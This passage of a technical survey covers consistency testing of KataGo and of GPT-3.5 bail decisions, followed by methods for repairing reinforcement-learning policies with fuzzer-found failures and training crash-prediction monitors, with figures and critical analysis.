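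Each game produced about 600,000 altered positions on average, too many for the examiner to evaluate. When the aim is to find wrong evaluations, a simple bound rules out more than 99% of them. If the stones change the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1, and the tested program must be wrong by at least 0.5, then its estimate for the altered position must differ from the examiner's original estimate by at least 0.4. Checking this takes only one evaluation by the tested program for each position.

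The next table shows the share of 19 games in which KataGo, as the program under test, could be led into a losing move.

| Positions KataGo searched ahead | With one added stone | With one or two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neural network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The last figure corresponds to 13 games. A game counts if even one of its many altered positions causes a failure, so these rates show that most games contain such mistakes, but not that KataGo makes them often. More search reduced failures here too, and 50 positions is a small search for a Go program.

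Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 failures. For 90% of them, they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and they accepted the rest after discussion. They recognised every losing move as a mistake when the program had used its neural network alone, but only 70% when it had searched ahead. For the other 30%, the only evidence of a mistake is the examiner's evaluation. This evidence is weaker than the proof in chess, since KataGo's examiner and the tested KataGo may misjudge the same positions. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues made the examiner consider the move that was best before they added the stones.

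Many of the failures seem to come from the order of the moves. The programs take the recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. In one example, KataGo's network found the right move again when the opponent's real last move was also in the recent history.

Lan and colleagues also tested a network that plays NoGo, a board game related to Go that has no human experts. The network had won all 1,000 games against a much weaker program, but in 10 of 20 test games they found a position where it made a mistake plain enough for the weaker program to identify.

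### Bail decisions by a language model

Consistency checks can also test decisions whose right answer people dispute. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from a real dataset. For each suspect, they made ten variants that differed only in having a better or worse criminal record. A model that grants bail to a suspect should also grant it to an otherwise identical suspect with a better record. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues used a similar relation in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* to test smaller models that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

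In 78 cases, or 5%, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it after the record was made worse. At least one decision in each pair was wrong, whatever standard a court should apply. As with the chess checks, passing does not show that a model's decisions are right, since a model that refused bail to everyone would pass.

These were single answers, not an agent's step-by-step actions, and the suspects' records contained only a few facts. The same study also found contradictions in forecasts by GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model at the time. GPT-4 estimated the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 1, but in 10.9% of 175 pairs the sum was off by more than 0.2. The reported failure rate for a check based on Bayes' rule was 58.8%, but much of the difference between the two rates comes from the scoring.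 The Bayes check takes the square root of the error, so a discrepancy of just over 0.04 counts as a failure.

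## Repairing and monitoring policies with the failures found

A developer who learns that Apollo stops for boxes beside its lane can change a margin in the planner. A neural network has no such margin to edit, so its developer has to train it further, and there are several ways to use the failures found by a fuzzer in that training. The developer can also use these failures to train a monitor, a second program that watches the policy and warns of a crash.

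Retraining changes how a network responds to many states at once, so it can cause new failures while removing old ones. A repaired policy therefore needs testing on starts not used in training. It also needs a check that it still does its job. In the braking example, a policy that always brakes never crashes from a solvable start, but it may stop a long way from the wall.

### Training on corrected actions

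Pang and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu aircraft networks by fine-tuning them on 13,600 frames from crashing runs and 13,600 from random runs. They labelled the frames from crashing runs by hand with the actions that would avoid a collision. After the repair, MDPFuzz found 29 crashes in 12 hours, down from 139. Average reward on 3,000 normal starts hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

The reward check shows that the repaired networks still fly normally, but it is weak evidence about new crashes. Even the fuzzer originally needed more than 1,000 mutants per crash, so 3,000 ordinary starts could easily miss a fault that the repair introduced.

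He and colleagues repeated the procedure with crashes from CureFuzz, which then found 55 crashes in the repaired networks. They reported a 73% reduction, although 55 is 79% below the average of 268 crashes that CureFuzz found before the repair. Each team retested only with the fuzzer that had supplied its training data.

A corrected label helps only if it comes before the crash is unavoidable. In the braking example's run from d = 26 at speed 5, the last point where correcting the label to "brake" can prevent the crash is d = 11. With that one correction, the car stops one unit from the wall. Unless the network generalises from 11 to 12, the policy still crashes from d = 12, because the car moves straight from 12 to 7, skipping 11.

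Search can replace the hand labelling. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) repaired agents that play Super Mario Bros. They first tested each agent in boundary states, where one wrong action can be fatal. They then took successful runs found by a genetic algorithm and collected the steps near each state where the agent had failed. They gradually raised the share of these steps in the training data from zero to half, and let the agent play another 5,000 episodes.

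As a control, the same agent trained without repair for another 15,000 episodes, the number used by two rounds of repair, including the search for successful runs. In level 3, the extra training made the agent no safer, while the first repair cut failed tests almost to zero. The repaired agent's reward stayed low because it now died at a point that the tests did not cover. A second round of repair, with successful runs from that point, fixed this.

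In level 4, the first repair fixed most of the failures it targeted but caused others elsewhere, making the agent less safe overall. The second round removed most of the new failures, though one test still failed in three of the five repetitions.

*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) applies the idea to robots. When the policy gets stuck, a separate skill takes over from that exact state and tries to recover, with at most three retries per run. Control then returns to the policy, which is later trained to imitate the repaired run. Repaired runs include states created by the policy's own mistakes, which a new demonstration from a clean start might never reach.

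### Starting training in the failing states

Reinforcement learning can also be used to search for a correction, by starting training episodes in states where the policy fails. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) do this during the original training. Before training starts, they generate 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, where one state is a relaxation (an easier version) of the other. They test the current policy on these pairs after every 2% of the training. If the policy earns less from the easier state in every repeated run, they add that state to a collection of bugs. They add a state several times if it fails several tests, so more training episodes start from it.

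Each new episode starts from a stored bug with probability

p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing all rewards by the largest. They set α to 0.5 in five of their six tasks. If recent rewards were 8, 10, 9 and 10, Δ is about 0.13 and p is about 0.43. When rewards swing more widely, p falls and the policy spends more time on ordinary starts.

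The method clearly reduced bugs in Lunar Lander and Highway compared with standard training at similar reward, and slightly reduced them in two grid games. Results were mixed for BipedalWalker and an intersection driving task. High-reward policies also became slightly less common. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in hard tasks the policy loses its ability to handle ordinary starts once it trains on bugs, and that it overfits when there are few bugs to train on. The bugs seem to have been counted on the same pool of states that supplied the training starts, so some of the improvement may not extend to new states.

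### Learning from a better policy

To repair the policy, He and colleagues collected every run in which Delta's challenger had earned more reward than the policy, and fine-tuned the policy on these whole runs with conservative Q-learning. They then tested the repaired policy on the known failures and with a new CureFuzz search.

| Environment | Failures in the first search | Still failing after repair | Failures in the new search | Mean reward before | Mean reward after |
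|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77 | 0 | 0 | 495.7 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 0 | 37 | −129.8 | −125.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 118 | 265 | −81.3 | −75.2 |
| Hopper | 154 | 40 | 106 | 3,162 | 3,247 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 6 | 105 | 3,926 | 4,399 |

Searching for failures again after a repair is a better test than rechecking the known ones. In Walker2D, the repair removed 98% of the known failures, but a new search still found 42% as many failures as the first search. In MountainCar, the repair removed all the known failures, but CureFuzz found 37 new ones.

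Both safety and reward improved in every environment, but the cause is less clear. He and colleagues did not fine-tune a policy on ordinary runs for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. CureFuzz also supplied the records that trained the challenger, so the new search is not independent of the repair.

### Replaying crashes more often

A developer can also train on the crashes as they are, without any corrections. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms draw their training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Kang and colleagues filled such a buffer for the BipedalWalker policy with 10,000 steps from crashing runs and 90,000 from its original training, and gave each crash step ten times the weight. Crashes therefore supplied

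(10 × 10,000) / (10 × 10,000 + 90,000) ≈ 53%

of the training examples, although the policy failed from only 1.6% of random starts.

They repaired the policy separately with the crashes from each fuzzer, then ran that fuzzer for another 12 hours. They also ran each repaired policy from the 1,000 random starts on which the original had failed 16 times. The last column gives their regression rate as a count, assuming the rate is the share of these starts from which only the repaired policy fails.

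| Source of the crashes | Crashes found before | Crashes found after | Failures in 1,000 random starts | New failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 17 | 13 |
| Diffusion method | 773 | 664 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 16 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2,418 | 1,414 | 19 | 15 |

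The repair that used crashes from quality-diversity search looks best when judged by the number of crashes its own fuzzer finds, which fell by 41.5%. However, its failure rate on random starts rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. This increase, from 16 failures to 19, could easily be chance, but the repair fixed 12 of the 16 original failures and caused 15 new ones. All six repairs replaced many old failures with new ones, which a developer would miss by looking only at the overall failure rate.

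Replaying a crash shows which actions went badly but not which would have worked. *LEAF* (2026) reports a related problem with robot policies that learn by imitation. Its experiment added failed runs, labelled as failures, to the fine-tuning data and then asked the policies for successful behaviour. Of 31 held-out tasks, the number solved within three attempts fell from 7 to 2 for one policy and from 6 to 1 for another. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the policies also trained on fewer successful runs, which may explain part of the drop.

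### Overfitting to one fuzzer

Kang and colleagues also tested each repaired policy with the other five methods. The table shows the change in the number of crashes found, so a plus sign means the policy got worse.

| Crashes used for repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Diffusion method | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −24% | 0% | −8% | +15% | −51% |
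| MDPFuzz | −11% | −20% | −1% | −9% | +24% | −59% |
| CureFuzz | +48% | +26% | 0% | −13% | +18% | −58% |
| Diffusion method | +28% | +15% | −2% | −14% | +18% | +3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −18% | −7% | −2% | −12% | −12% | −80% |
| Quality-diversity search | +15% | +31% | −2% | −20% | +22% | −42% |

No repair increased the number of crashes found by the fuzzer used for that repair, but 12 of the 30 tests with a different method found more crashes than before. This is overfitting to a test generator, where the policy improves on the kinds of start that one fuzzer tends to produce but may get worse on others. In the braking example, a fuzzer that tried only d = 11, 16, 21 and 26 at speed 5 would make the repair look complete after the single correction at d = 11.

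The random-testing column is the best guide to performance on ordinary starts, because 12 hours of random testing covers far more than 1,000 of them. Random testing found 15% more crashes after the quality-diversity repair, which supports the suspicion about quality-diversity search. Four of the five other repairs reduced the crashes found by quality-diversity search by more than 41.5%, so that reduction is also less impressive than it looks.

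The CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz columns are not very informative. CureFuzz seems to drop a seed after its first crash, which would make its count insensitive to repairs. SeqDivFuzz found 98 to 105 crashes in the policies that supposedly got worse against it, but it had found 97 in the original policy in the main benchmark. That leaves six substantial increases in crashes, all in the random-testing and MDPFuzz columns. They followed repairs with CureFuzz, the diffusion method or quality-diversity search.

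Even these results depend on which count is the baseline. Random testing's highest count after any repair was 6,502, which is worse than the baseline of 4,399 in this experiment but better than the 8,026 in the main benchmark.

Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz improved the policy against every method, although SeqDivFuzz had found just 85. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of those crashes. The number of crashes mattered less than it might have, because every repair used 10,000 crash steps, whether from 85 crashes or 8,952. These results come from one walking policy, so the fuzzers could well rank differently as sources of training data elsewhere.

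### Monitoring a policy while it runs

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and intervene while it runs. In *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci extract rules describing which decisions a policy makes and avoids. They use knowledge of the task to generalise the rules, then check which ones improve performance when enforced. An improvement also reveals a weakness, because the policy had not learned the general rule.

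A monitor has to detect danger without being given the right action. Pang and colleagues noticed that neuron activations differed between crashing and normal runs, and built a monitor from them. It groups known activations into normal and abnormal clusters and raises an alarm when a new one is too far from the normal clusters. They used 6,000 examples, half of them abnormal, and kept 20% for testing.

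The detector's AUC was above 0.78 for every policy. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen abnormal example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so a detector at 0.78 is useful but far from reliable. Splitting the data randomly may have inflated these scores, because neighbouring frames from one run can end up in both the training and the test data. Unlike MDPFuzz, the detector needs access to the network's internals.

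Kang and colleagues trained monitors on observations and actions instead. The monitor received the last 25 steps before the crash for a run that crashed, and 25 consecutive steps from a random point for a normal run. They trained one monitor on each fuzzer's crashes and tested it on crashes from all six methods, using data in which 30% of the examples were crashes.

Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100%. The false-positive rate, the share of normal examples that set off an alarm, was below 1% in 28 of the 36 combinations and never above 5.2%. But a monitor that never raised an alarm would already be 70% accurate on this data. The least accurate combination, a monitor trained on random testing's crashes and tested on CureFuzz's, had a false-positive rate of 0.24%. If m is the share of crashes it missed, then

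0.3m + 0.7 × 0.0024 = 0.068,

so m is about 0.22. The monitor missed more than a fifth of the crashes.

False alarms also matter more in use than in a balanced test. A 300-step run contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps. If each window has a 0.24% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, about 2.8% of normal runs would set off an alarm. Only 1.6% of random starts led to a crash, so there would be more false alarms than crashes. A monitor that checked after every step would probably raise even more false alarms.

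The larger problem is the choice of the last 25 steps. BipedalWalker simulates 50 steps per second, so the window covers the half second before the robot hits the ground. By then it may already be falling, and a falling robot is easy to tell from one walking normally. The choice of window could also explain why the monitors work across fuzzers even though the repairs often do not, since falls with different causes can look alike at the end.

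A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to prevent the crash. In the braking example, the car crashes on the sixth step from d = 26 at speed 5, but it has to start braking by the fourth to avoid this. A monitor that recognised only the last two states before impact would always warn too late, even if it were perfectly accurate.

A tester could measure the warning time by ending the window 10, 25 or 50 steps before the crash and seeing how quickly accuracy falls. The normal examples should include stumbles the robot recovered from, because a monitor has to distinguish those from the start of a fall. *SMARLA* (2023) comes closer to what a user needs, because it estimates the probability of a safety violation throughout the run and aims to predict violations as early as possible. An early warning still needs a fallback, such as a second controller, that can make the policy safe in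 the time left.
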